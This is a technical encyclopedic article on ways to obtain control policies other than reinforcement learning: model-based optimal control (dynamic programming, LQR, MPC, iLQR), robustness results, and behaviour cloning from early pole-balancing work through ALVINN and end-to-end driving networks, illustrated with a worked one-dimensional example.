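# Alternatives to reinforcement learning for producing control policies

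## Control policies and what counts as an alternative to reinforcement learning

A control policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to an action. A simple thermostat's policy is to switch the heating on when the room is colder than the setting. Aircraft autopilots, robot arms and chess programs use much larger policies, and in some recent robots the policy is a neural network with billions of adjustable parameters. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to produce a policy. The system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores each step, and adjusts its policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Since the 1950s, engineers and computer scientists have also computed policies from equations, copied them from people, searched for them among random candidates, planned afresh at every step, and trained networks to predict which action leads to a desired result.

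Control engineers describe these rules in terms of a controller that acts on a plant and keeps a cost low, while machine-learning researchers describe them in terms of an agent that acts on an environment and collects reward. The setup is the same, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, and a reward is a cost with its sign flipped. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses "feedback controller" and "policy" as synonyms. "Policy" can be a little broader than "control law", though. In a book chapter on robot learning, Watson, Urain and colleagues note that it typically covers both the control law and the trajectory generator, which lays out the path for the control law to follow. Classical robotics treats the two separately.

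### States, actions and costs

The state x is the set of numbers that describe the system at one moment, such as the position and speed of a cart. The action u is whatever the policy can set, such as the force on the cart. The dynamics determine how the state changes: xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ), where t counts time steps and w stands for disturbances such as wind. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Engineers may derive a model from physics, estimate one from data, or do without one. A policy π is deterministic if it gives a single action, u = π(x), and stochastic if it gives a probability distribution over actions.

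Sensors seldom measure the whole state x. They provide an observation y = h(x, v), where v is measurement noise. A single camera frame shows where a cart is but not how fast it is moving, so a policy that uses only the latest frame can do worse than one that also uses earlier frames. Designers therefore give the policy the last few observations or use a network with memory. When the policy has the full state, and the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard setting for RL and for much of optimal control.

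A reward r(x, u) scores one step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. For runs with no fixed end, researchers usually multiply the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. This keeps the sum finite and gives earlier rewards more weight. In an example from Murphy with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 when it is 15 steps away and 0.84 when it is 17 steps away.

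A one-dimensional problem is enough to compare the methods. The goal is to bring a position x to zero. Each step adds the action u to x and costs x² + u², where x² penalises distance from zero and u² penalises effort. The reward is −(x² + u²). This problem is the simplest case of the linear quadratic regulator, a class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Watson and colleagues show that the best policy for this class can be calculated exactly. In this case it has the form u = −kx, so the only unknown is k.

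If the position starts at x = 1 and k = 0, it never moves, and the cost is 1 per step forever. With k = 1, the position reaches zero in one step, for a total cost of 1 + 1 = 2. With k = ½, the distance to zero halves at each step, and the total cost is 5/3, or about 1.67. In general, the total cost is (1 + k²) / (k(2 − k)) for k between 0 and 2; for any other k, the position never settles at zero. The best k lies between ½ and 1, and the methods differ in what they need to find it.

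### How reinforcement learning finds a policy

RL is meant for the case without a known model of the dynamics, which Murphy describes as the core problem of RL. If the model is known and the states are few enough to list, dynamic programming can compute the best policy without any trials, by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters θ directly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) sets out the classic version, REINFORCE, in which each update moves θ in the direction ∇ log π(u|x; θ) · (R − b), where R is the return that followed the action and b is a baseline, such as the average return so far. In the running example, let the policy draw u at random around −kx, with k = 0.5. From x = 1 the average action is −0.5; suppose the draw is −0.7. A larger k would have made that draw more likely, so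 the update raises k if the return exceeded the baseline and lowers it if the return fell short. Subtracting the baseline makes the update less noisy and leaves it correct on average. The formula doesn't include the dynamics f, so the method can work on systems that nobody knows how to model.

Value-based methods instead estimate Q(x, u), the expected return from taking action u in state x and acting as well as possible from then on. After each trial step, Q-learning moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards r + γ max Q(x′, u′), the reward received plus the discounted best estimate from the next state x′. In the example, the action u = −1 from x = 1 brings a reward of −2 and leads to x = 0, where the best future return is 0, so Q(1, −1) moves towards −2. The policy is then to take the action with the highest Q. Finding that action is easy when there are only a few and hard when u can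 take any value. The first well-known version with deep networks played Atari games that had between 4 and 18 actions. With neural networks, the estimates can also diverge. Policy gradients handle continuous actions easily but often converge slowly, because returns vary so much from run to run. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches, using a learned value function to reduce the variance of the policy updates.

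These methods require little prior knowledge, but they need a reward function and a great many trials. Murphy reports that strong Atari programs use millions of frames, equivalent to many days of play at normal speed, to reach a level that people reach in minutes, and that an OpenAI robot-hand controller needed 100 years of simulated experience to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Robotics groups commonly train the policy in a simulator and then transfer it to hardware.

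Reinforcement learning (RL) also requires exploration, which means sometimes taking actions that the current estimates rank lower, since an untried action yields no evidence. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a Q-learning network that learns to swing up and balance a pole on a cart. Even with only three actions (push left, push right or don't push), performance fluctuates during training and sometimes gets worse, partly because of the random exploratory moves. They also stress that standard RL doesn't guarantee that the controller will respect safety limits during or after training.

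### Other routes to a policy

Most of the alternatives replace trial and error with something that somebody has to supply.

| Route | What it needs | How the policy comes about | On the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing a controller | A known dynamics model and a cost | Solve equations for the best policy | Derive k from x + u and x² + u² |
| Behaviour cloning | Demonstrations by an expert | Learn to predict the expert's action from the state | Fit k to recorded pairs of x and u |
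| Evolution and random search | A score for whole policies | Vary the policy, run it, keep what scores well | Try many values of k and compare total costs |
| Planner as teacher | A planner, with a model to plan on | Record the planner's choices and train a network to reproduce them | Plan from many values of x, then fit k to the plans |
| Outcome conditioning | Recorded runs with their outcomes | Learn to predict the action from the state and the result that followed, then ask for a good result | Predict u from x and the total cost, then ask for a low cost |
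| Planning with a learned model | Recorded state changes and a cost | Fit a dynamics model, then look a few steps ahead before each action | Estimate "next x = x + u" from data, then choose u by looking ahead |

The easiest information to supply depends on the task. Recording a good driver is easier than writing a reward for good driving, and Murphy names driving and conversation as tasks that suit imitation for this reason. For an electric motor, the equations are in textbooks. If a planner already gives good actions but takes too long to compute each one, a network can be trained to copy it and run faster.

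Training methods can also be combined. Schoellig and colleagues observe that imitation is a core part of training large robot models, often together with RL, so a single policy may have gone through two or three kinds of training. Whether such a policy was trained with RL is a separate question for each stage.

### Where the line falls

As a working rule, a training method counts as an alternative to RL if it does not update the policy using rewards from the policy's own trial actions. Trials include those run in a simulator or a learned model. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) similarly defines RL as learning policies "through iterations of trials and evaluations". Schoellig and colleagues likewise contrast trial and error using a reward signal with mimicking an expert.

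Some writers define reinforcement learning more broadly, largely because the term names a problem as well as a family of methods. If RL is the problem of choosing actions over time to collect reward, then nearly any method that yields a good policy counts as RL. Murphy's survey of RL takes roughly this view. It has a section on imitation learning, and elsewhere describes behaviour cloning as a simple and widely used method of offline RL (RL from a fixed set of recorded data), although cloning uses no reward. Two recent textbooks treat RL and imitation learning separately. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists them as separate topics under robot decision making, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives each its own chapter. The narrower usage is more helpful for questions about how a policy was trained, because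 the broad one groups together methods that have only their purpose in common.

Evolution strategies, which randomly perturb a policy's parameters and move towards the versions that score well, are harder to classify. Murphy puts them in his chapter on policy-based RL. In their AI textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth also put the section *13.2 Evolutionary Algorithms* in the RL chapter, but they contrast these algorithms with the chapter's other methods, which learn after every action and improve parts of the policy instead of the policy as a whole. That contrast is the best reason for calling evolution an alternative. It uses only a run's final score, ignoring which states the run passed through and which action came before which reward. On a strict reading of the rule, evolution still doesn't qualify, because the score is usually a sum of rewards that the policy's own actions earned.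 It is therefore an alternative only in a weak sense, and should be expected to share any hazard that comes from maximising a badly chosen score.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is only partly RL, though it is usually called RL. Its training fits the policy network to the moves that a search selects, so the policy update by itself is learning from a planner. The results of its own games affect the policy only indirectly, through a value estimate that guides the search.

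Conversely, adversarial imitation starts from demonstrations but trains the policy with RL. A second network learns to tell the expert's actions from the policy's, and its output serves as the reward for the policy's own trials. Under the rule, this counts as RL with a learned reward. So does inverse RL, which infers a reward function from demonstrations and then usually uses an ordinary RL algorithm to train a policy on it.

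A method that uses a learned dynamics model can be RL or an alternative to it, depending on how it uses the model. If the model only supplies simulated trials for an RL algorithm, the method is RL under the rule. If the system uses the model to look ahead and pick its next action, with no policy trained on the rewards, it is doing model predictive control with a model learned from data, which is an alternative under the rule. Murphy counts both of these main uses as model-based RL.

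The rule is hardest to apply to offline RL. The recorded rewards followed another policy's actions, so taken literally, the rule makes every offline method an alternative, including offline Q-learning, which uses nearly the same update as online Q-learning. It makes more sense to class offline Q-learning as RL, because it still pushes the policy towards whichever action has the highest estimated return, even when the estimate is wrong. Outcome conditioning is further from RL. It is supervised learning on recorded runs with the result as an extra input, and it uses the return only to label the data and, later, to specify the result the policy should aim for.

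## Controllers computed from a model, 1950s to 1990s

An engineer who knows a system's dynamics and can express the goal as a function to minimize can calculate a policy without any trials. Much of the theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when digital computers were making such calculations practical. Oil and chemical companies began to make the approach widespread in industry in the 1970s.

### Dynamic programming

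The most general method is dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman set out in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954). It produces a rule that gives the next decision from the current state. The alternative is to list every possible sequence of decisions, compute what each would return and take the best, but with 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps there are 10²⁰ sequences, far too many to list. Bellman argued that listing sequences also demands too much information, because nobody needs to settle the later decisions until the system gets there.

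To find the rule, Bellman used what he called the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it leads to. Let Vₙ(x) be the lowest possible cost from state x with n steps to go, and let g(x, u) be the cost of one step. Then

Vₙ(x) = minimum over u of [ g(x, u) + Vₙ₋₁(f(x, u)) ].

Bellman's first version maximises a return that depends only on the final state, while control engineers usually add up costs along the way. The computation runs backwards in time. V₀ is the cost of ending in each state, V₁ is computed from V₀, V₂ from V₁, and so on. The policy takes the action that achieves the minimum in each state. With 1,000 states, the 20-step problem takes 20 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000 evaluations. If the dynamics are random, the formula uses the average of Vₙ₋₁ over the possible next states.

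One of Bellman's examples has two gold mines and a single machine. In the first mine, which holds an amount x, the machine extracts a fraction r of the gold with probability p and otherwise breaks for good. In the second, which holds y, it extracts a fraction s with probability q. The best policy compares prx/(1 − p) with qsy/(1 − q), which is the expected gain from each mine divided by the risk of breakage, and sends the machine to the mine with the larger ratio. The choice depends only on how much gold is left in each mine. Bellman warned that such simple rules fail in more complicated problems, where the equation usually has no neat solution and a computer has to approximate the answer.

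Dynamic programming avoids checking every sequence of actions, but its table still grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. If the table allows 100 values for each variable, a pole on a cart, which has four variables (two positions and two speeds), needs 100 million entries. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 variables and needs 10²⁸ entries. Bellman (1957), in *Dynamic programming and the computational solution of feedback design control problems*, looked for control problems that reduce to functions of one or two variables. Faster computers have helped only a little. Schoellig and colleagues note that computing safe regions on a grid, a closely related calculation, still scales exponentially with the number of state variables. Most later methods avoid the table by either restricting the problem to a form that can be solved with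 a formula or computing actions only for the states that the system is likely to visit.

### The maximum principle

In the Soviet Union, Lev Pontryagin had developed a different approach by 1958, as the course notes *Introduction to Optimal Control* recount. The maximum principle gives conditions that one optimal trajectory must satisfy from one starting state. It works in continuous time, where f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes. Each state variable gets a companion, the costate λ, which measures how much the remaining cost would rise if that state variable were slightly larger. At every instant the optimal action minimises

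H = g(x, u) + λ · f(x, u),

the running cost plus the cost of where the action is taking the state. (With the opposite sign convention the minimum becomes a maximum, hence the name.) The costate changes at the rate −∂H/∂x. Solving these equations can be awkward, because some of the conditions apply at the start of the trajectory and others at the end.

The principle can be used to find the fastest way to bring a cart to rest at position zero. Let the acceleration u lie between −1 and 1 m/s². The part of H that depends on u is λ₂u, where λ₂ is the costate of the speed, so the best u is always one of the two extremes. Because λ₂ changes linearly with time, it can change sign only once. The fastest motion is therefore full acceleration followed by full braking. A cart that starts at rest one metre away accelerates for one second and brakes for one second. Pontryagin derived this on/off law in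 1962.

The principle normally yields a plan, a list of actions over time, which may no longer work if a gust of wind pushes the cart. In this example, the plan is easy to turn into a policy. As the cart approaches zero at speed v, the policy starts braking when the remaining distance falls to v²/2. For larger systems, engineers usually keep the plan and add a separate feedback controller to hold the system close to it.

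### The linear quadratic regulator

If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, Bellman's equation has an exact solution that remains easy to compute with many state variables. Rudolf Kalman published it in 1960. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017) explain in *Kalman on dynamics and control* how much this changed the field. Earlier theory dealt mostly with systems that had one input and one output, and described them by their response to signals of different frequencies. Kalman described a system by its state instead, which made it natural to treat many inputs and outputs together. He traced the control problem to work by Wiener and Hall around 1943, and Merriam had solved a single-input version in 1959, but Kalman's was the first general solution to lead to efficient algorithms. Engineers on the Apollo lunar landing programme were soon using it extensively.

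In the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the state follows xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ and each step costs xᵀQx + uᵀRu. The matrix Q sets how much each deviation from zero matters, and R sets the price of effort. The lowest total cost from x has the form xᵀPx, where P solves the Riccati equation:

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA.

The best policy is u = −Kx, where K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. Standard software solves the equation for P numerically. If the inputs can influence every unstable part of the system, and each of those parts affects the cost, the controller always brings the state to zero.

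In the running example, each step adds u to the position x and costs x² + u², so A, B, Q and R all equal 1. The calculation is short enough to do by hand:

1. Suppose that the lowest future cost from any position x is Px². The best action minimises x² + u² + P(x + u)².
2. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −Px/(1 + P).
3. Putting this action back into the expression gives a cost of (1 + P/(1 + P))x². This must equal Px², so P² = P + 1.
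4. The positive solution is P = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, and the gain is k = P/(1 + P) ≈ 0.618.

The policy is u = −0.618x. Each step leaves 1 − 0.618 = 0.382 of the distance, so a position of 1 becomes 0.382, then 0.146, then 0.056. The total cost from x = 1 is 1.618, compared with 1.667 for k = ½ and 2 for k = 1.

Bellman's 1954 paper also describes another way to reach the same answer, which he called approximation in policy space. The method starts with any reasonable policy, calculates its cost, and then chooses the actions that would be best if that cost applied from the next step on. The new policy is never worse than the old one. For example, starting from k = ½, whose cost is (5/3)x², the method gives an improved gain of (5/3)/(8/3) = 0.625. The new policy's cost is 1.6182x², which is within 0.02% of the optimum.

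The solution is optimal only for the cost function the engineer chose. If the penalty on effort is 10u² instead of u², the Riccati equation becomes P² = P + 10 and the gain drops to 0.27, which makes the controller much gentler. Engineers choose the weights by judgement, commonly starting with diagonal Q and R and larger weights on the variables that matter most.

LQR also requires the full state. When only noisy measurements are available, a Kalman filter, also from 1960, can estimate the state. At each step the filter predicts the next state from the model, compares the predicted measurement with the real one, and corrects the estimate by a fraction of the difference. The correction gain comes from the same type of Riccati equation as the one used in LQR. Feeding the estimate into the LQR policy gives the linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is optimal if the model is exact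 and the noise is Gaussian.

### Model predictive control

Aerospace engineers took up LQG quickly, but it had little effect in refineries and chemical plants. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, give several reasons. A plant usually makes the most money when it runs at a limit, such as a maximum temperature, and LQG theory generally didn't deal with limits. Plants are also nonlinear, differ from one another, and change as their catalysts age, so deriving an accurate model from physics is rarely worth the money. The biggest obstacle may have been that many plant engineers had never encountered LQG or thought it impractical.

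Model predictive control (MPC) originated in these plants. Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their version, dynamic matrix control, in 1973, and Cutler and Ramaker presented it at a conference in 1979. Richalet and colleagues had independently described a similar system, IDCOM, in 1976. The idea itself was older. Propoi had described a controller with a moving horizon in 1963, and a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus outlines the whole procedure. Qin and Badgwell credit industry with making it work on operating plants.

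At each time step, an MPC controller measures the state x₀ and chooses actions u₀, …, u_N₋₁ that minimise

g(x₀, u₀) + g(x₁, u₁) + … + g(x_N₋₁, u_N₋₁) + h(x_N),

where the states follow the model and every state and action must stay within its limits. N is the horizon and h is the terminal cost, a charge for where the plan ends. The controller carries out only u₀. At the next step it measures the state again and solves the whole problem afresh. Discarding the rest of the plan looks wasteful, but re-planning from a new measurement is how the controller responds to disturbances and to errors in the model. The policy is never written down as a formula. It consists of the optimisation itself, which gives an action for any state that the system reaches.

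The early industrial models were simple. Dynamic matrix control predicted each output as a weighted sum of past changes to the inputs, with weights that described how the output responds to a sudden step in an input. IDCOM instead used the response to a brief pulse, which its developers estimated from plant tests. The policy was therefore calculated, although the model could come from data. Richalet and colleagues explained that holding a temperature steadier is worth little in itself, but is profitable because it lets operators move the target closer to a limit without crossing it. They reported a gain of $150,000 a year on one refinery distillation column.

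A plan with a short horizon leaves out everything that happens afterwards, so the controller can fail to correct the system or even let it become unstable. In the running example, with a horizon of one step and no terminal cost, the controller minimises x² + u², so it chooses u = 0 every time and the position never changes. If the dynamics were xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ, the same controller would let the position double at every step.

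Adding a terminal cost of x² fixes this. Horizons of one, two and three steps then give gains of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.615, which approach the optimal 0.618. With a terminal cost of 1.618x², even a one-step horizon gives exactly the optimal gain, because this terminal cost equals the true cost of everything after the horizon. The other common method is a terminal constraint, which here requires each plan to end at zero. The same three horizons then give gains of 1, 0.667 and 0.625, which approach the optimum from above.

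The terminal constraint guarantees stability because it makes the planned cost fall at every step until the state reaches zero. Suppose the controller has a plan that ends at zero. After carrying out the first action, it could keep the rest of the plan and add one step of doing nothing at zero, which has zero cost. If the model is correct, this leftover plan still respects all the limits, and its cost is lower than the old plan's by the cost of the step just taken. The new optimal plan has at most the cost of the leftover plan, so its cost is also lower than the old plan's. A terminal cost works in the same way if, near zero, some action always reduces it by at least the cost of the step. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. A terminal cost of x² is too small to meet it, yet the gain of 0.5 still brings the position to zero.

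The same argument shows that the controller never runs out of valid plans, which could otherwise happen. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose planning horizon is too short. By the time an obstacle falls within the horizon, no sequence of actions can stop the car before it hits the obstacle.

Qin and Badgwell found that no commercial product on the market around 1999 made full use of these stability results. Engineers tested controllers in simulation before switching them on, although they couldn't simulate every combination of active limits. Most products also treated limits on outputs as soft, so the controller could cross them but incurred a penalty in the optimisation. Strict output limits can leave the optimiser without a solution after a large disturbance.

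### Nonlinear systems

Most robots and vehicles have nonlinear dynamics, so the LQR formula doesn't apply to them directly. Engineers often replace the dynamics with a linear approximation around an operating point. For a pendulum balanced upright, gravity contributes a term proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle from vertical, and the approximation replaces sin θ with θ. The error is about 0.5% at 10 degrees and 57% at 90 degrees, so a controller based on the approximation can balance the pendulum but may well fail to swing it up.

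Iterative LQR extends the approximation to whole movements. It starts from a guess at the sequence of actions and then repeats four steps:

1. Simulate the sequence with the full nonlinear model to get a trajectory.
2. At each point on the trajectory, approximate the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic.
3. Solve the resulting LQR problem backwards in time. This gives a correction kₜ to each action and a feedback gain Kₜ.
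4. Simulate the nonlinear model again with the actions uₜ = ūₜ − kₜ − Kₜ(xₜ − x̄ₜ), where ūₜ and x̄ₜ are the old actions and states.

The loop stops when the cost hardly improves. It produces a planned movement and feedback gains that correct small departures from it. The computation grows linearly with the length of the movement and only polynomially with the number of state variables, so the method avoids the curse of dimensionality. However, the policy is good only near one trajectory, and that trajectory is the best only among similar ones, so a poor first guess can lead to a poor movement. Gammelli and colleagues advise limiting the size of each correction, because a large one can take the system to states where the approximation is no longer accurate.

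Differential dynamic programming is nearly the same algorithm, but it also includes the curvature of the dynamics in step 3. It often needs fewer iterations on strongly nonlinear systems, but each iteration takes more computation. Either method can be the optimiser inside an MPC controller, which recomputes the movement while the robot carries it out.

### Wrong models

All these controllers depend on the model, and real systems never match their models exactly. Feedback corrects much of the resulting error. In the running example, suppose the motor is b times as strong as the model assumes, so the position actually changes by bu. With k = 0.618, each step multiplies the position by 1 − 0.618b, and the position still settles at zero for any b between 0 and 3.24. If b is negative, every action moves the position further from zero. Feedback also limits the effect of disturbances. When b = 1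 and an unknown push of up to 0.1 arrives at every step, the position ends up within 0.1/0.618 ≈ 0.16 of zero.

By the 1970s, control theorists had proved that the continuous-time LQR always has a comfortable safety margin of this kind. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed with a counterexample that LQG, which adds the Kalman filter, has no guaranteed margin, though many had hoped it would.

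Doyle's example has two state variables, one input and one noisy measurement. Let q be the weight on the state in the cost and σ the strength of the disturbances assumed in the filter's design, and write f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the real motor is m times as strong as in the model, the system can be stable only if m is less than 1 + 1/(df). With q = σ = 1, a motor 6% stronger than modeled makes the system unstable. With q = σ = 1,000, a motor 0.1% stronger is enough. Increasing q and σ can make the margin arbitrarily small, even though each controller is optimal for its model. The filter contributes to this sensitivity because it uses the model to interpret the measurements.

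Doyle proved that an optimal LQG controller isn't necessarily robust, so engineers have to check the margins of each design. He didn't show that LQG controllers are usually fragile. In his example, reducing the penalty on control effort or assuming more noise shrinks the margin, although engineers often made these changes in the hope of a more robust controller. Control theorists went on to develop robust control, which designs a controller for a whole range of possible models. This protects against errors within that range, usually with some loss of performance.

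Contact is a harder problem for robots. In their 2024 lectures *Robot Learning*, Toussaint and Hönig consider the standard methods entirely adequate when the task concerns only the robot's own body, whose shape, masses and joints are known. Once the robot has to walk or handle objects, forces switch on and off abruptly as surfaces touch and separate, and a linear approximation made on one side of that switch doesn't hold on the other. An object that the robot isn't touching doesn't respond to small changes in the robot's movement, so an optimiser that improves plans by small adjustments gets no signal that reaching for the object would help. Friction, sticking and slipping are difficult to model, and a few numbers can't describe the shape of a soft object such as a cloth. Toussaint and Hönig regard walking as more complicated but still manageable, and manipulation as considerably harder.

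The methods also require someone to write the goal as a mathematical cost function, usually a smooth one. This is simple for a target temperature or a joint angle but much harder for folding laundry neatly, even with a perfect model of the cloth.

### Industrial use

By the end of 1999, the vendors in Qin and Badgwell's survey had reported more than 4,600 applications of MPC, over twice as many as five years earlier. Of the applications whose industry was known, 67% were in refining. The largest single controller, in a plant making olefins (raw materials for plastics), handled 603 outputs and 283 inputs. These totals are rough because each vendor decided what to count as one application. The totals also leave out systems that companies such as Eastman Chemical had built for themselves.

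MPC seldom replaced the simpler controllers underneath it. Most industrial loops use PID control, which sets the action to a weighted sum of the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. A PID controller needs three well-chosen weights but usually no model. In a typical refinery of the 1990s, PID loops adjusted valves every second, an MPC controller updated the loops' targets every minute, and optimisers above it chose the most profitable operating point every hour or day.

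In a survey by the International Federation of Automatic Control, IFAC (2018), 91% of respondents said that PID had a high impact in industry, and 62% said the same of MPC. Asked about the future, which a follow-up article, IFAC (2019), specifies as five years ahead, 85% expected a high impact from MPC and 78% from PID. The article also reports with regret that only about a quarter saw a high impact from robust, nonlinear or adaptive control. The survey measured opinions about impact, not how many controllers of each type are running. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) similarly reports that in the process industries PID still dominates individual loops and MPC has been the most successful of the advanced methods.

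Chemical processes suited the slow computers of the 1970s because they change over minutes or hours. Faster hardware has since made MPC practical for machines that move quickly. Gammelli and colleagues (October 2026) count it among the most widely applied control methods, alongside PID and LQR, and report that robots may solve the planning problem tens or hundreds of times a second. A drone can have much the same layers of control as a refinery, but they run faster. In their example, a planner updates the route about 10 times a second, and a flight controller running at about 200 times a second follows it.

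Current research often combines MPC with machine learning. The survey by Schoellig and colleagues describes MPC that uses dynamics models learned from data, MPC that serves as an expert for neural networks to imitate, and safety filters that use MPC to check the actions of other policies.

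## Controllers copied from people, 1960s to 2016

People can often do tasks they couldn't put into equations. A driver can stay in lane without the dynamics model or cost function that a calculated controller would need. Imitation learning takes advantage of this. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* divides it into behaviour cloning, which copies an expert's actions, and inverse reinforcement learning (inverse RL), which infers the goal behind them.

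Behaviour cloning is supervised learning. It takes recorded states xᵢ and expert actions uᵢ and finds the policy parameters θ that minimise Σ ℓ(π(xᵢ; θ), uᵢ), where ℓ is a loss such as the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's. In the running example, with the policy u = −kx, least squares gives k = −Σxᵢuᵢ / Σxᵢ². If a person chooses −0.7 at x = 1 and −0.2 at x = 0.5, the fitted gain is 0.8/1.25 = 0.64, which is close to the optimal 0.618 even though neither action was close to optimal.

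### The first clones

The earliest well-known clone balanced a pole on a cart. Widrow and Smith (1964), in *Pattern-Recognizing Control Systems*, trained an Adaline, a single artificial neuron that multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. The inputs represented the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, and the output was a push to the left or right. The teacher was a controller that was already balancing the pole. After each example, the training rule moves the weighted sum w·x towards the teacher's choice d by adding η(d − w·x)x to the weights w, where x is the list of inputs and η is a small step size. In another 1964 paper, Widrow stated the general principle that if patterns represent the states of a system, learning to control the system is the same problem as learning to classify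 the patterns.

Tolat and Widrow (1988) replaced the four measurements with pictures. The input was a pair of 5 × 11-pixel images taken 100 milliseconds apart to capture the pole's motion. One neuron with 110 weights and a threshold was enough to balance the pole. After 1,000 training cycles on 4,225 image pairs, its error was 3.4%.

In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst and colleagues copied human pilots in a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same route 30 times while the simulator logged their actions. The researchers kept each pilot's data separate because the pilots flew differently, and a mixture of styles would have been harder to copy. They divided the route into seven stages, such as take-off and the first turn. For each stage, a program built one decision tree for each of four controls, making 28 trees per pilot. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on quantities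 such as altitude and heading, with a control setting at the end of each branch. The researchers converted the trees into autopilot code and let it fly the simulator.

Bratko (1997) lists similar work on pole balancing, an F-16 simulator and cranes. The clones worked in every domain researchers tried. They sometimes outperformed the people they copied, partly because fitting a rule to many examples averages out a person's random slips, as in the calculation of k above. But the clones could fail when conditions changed a little.

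### ALVINN

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version, which Pomerleau described in *ALVINN* (1989), learned from 1,200 computer-generated road images instead of copying a human driver. Each image was labelled with the turn that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The network had 1,217 inputs: a 30 × 32 camera image, an 8 × 32 image from a laser range finder, and one unit that indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These fed 29 hidden units and then 46 outputs, of which 45 represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

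On new simulated images, the network's output was within two units of the correct direction about 90% of the time. On a real 400-metre path through woods, it drove the van at half a metre per second. The university's best conventional vision program drove the same path about as accurately at one metre per second, but it took many months to develop, while the network trained in half an hour.

In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau switched to training a network to copy a human driver. The new network was smaller, with 960 camera inputs, 5 hidden units, 30 outputs and about 5,000 weights. It trained while a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour, with each camera image as the input and the driver's current steering direction as the target.

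A competent driver stays near the centre of the road, so the recordings contain no examples of how to return to it. Pomerleau created these examples with software that shifted each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of place. For each shifted image, the software used geometry to correct the steering target so that it would bring the van back, which added a small amount of conventional control engineering to the human data.

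Training on a long straight stretch could also make the network lose its ability to take bends, so the program kept a buffer of 200 images. Each new camera image and its 14 shifted copies replaced 15 old ones. Ten of these were the images on which the network's error was lowest, and the other five were chosen at random. The random replacements gradually cleared out images recorded during the driver's mistakes. After about 50 rounds, or five minutes of driving, the network could steer by itself, including on stretches of road that weren't in the training data.

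Separate networks learned to drive on a dirt track, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway. They drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, and went up to half a mile before the road ended or they reached a difficult intersection. In *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1992), Pomerleau reported that a network trained on two miles of highway drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour. Its training also included artificial examples of rare events, because a four-minute recording might contain no passing cars, and the network could then steer erratically when one appeared.

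RALPH, a program that estimated the road's curvature from features in the image, steered the best-known automated drive across North America. In 1995 it steered a Carnegie Mellon minivan for all but 50 of the 2,850 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, however, credits an earlier system, ALVINN, with driving across the continent.

Later researchers kept ALVINN's basic design but used larger networks. *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (2005) describes a network that mapped raw pixels from two cameras directly to steering angles. The network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters across the whole image and so needed fewer weights for a given image size. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at Nvidia trained a network with about 250,000 parameters on some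 72 hours of human driving. It drove ten miles of a New Jersey highway without intervention. The researchers still needed examples of recovery, so they added cameras to the left and right of the main one and paired their images with steering targets that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds.

ALVINN also had trouble where more than one action was reasonable. Pomerleau found that at a fork the network could favour both branches at once, so its chosen direction swung back and forth between them. Cloning with a squared-error loss can do worse because it averages the demonstrated actions. If half the drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the lowest average error is to drive straight at the tree. Diffusion policies, a more recent type of robot controller, avoid this by drawing one action from a learned distribution.

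Extra inputs can also make a clone worse. In the original ALVINN, the road's brightness relative to its surroundings was both an input (from the previous image) and an output (for the current one). The two values were nearly always the same, so the network could have learned to copy the input without using the image of the road. To prevent this, Pomerleau set the input at random early in training. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, show that the problem is general. In their example, a clone whose input includes the dashboard learns to brake whenever the brake light is on. This rule predicts the expert's recorded actions very well, but the light is a result of braking, so the clone doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

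### Why copies drift

The textbook chapter *An Invitation to Imitation* shows how badly plain cloning can fail on an easy problem. A person drives a car around a track in a video game, and linear regression learns to predict the steering angle from the screen image. The predictions are about as accurate on held-out human driving as on the training data, so the regression isn't overfitting. Yet the cloned driver leaves the track three or four times per lap, and training on more human driving doesn't fix this, however much is added.

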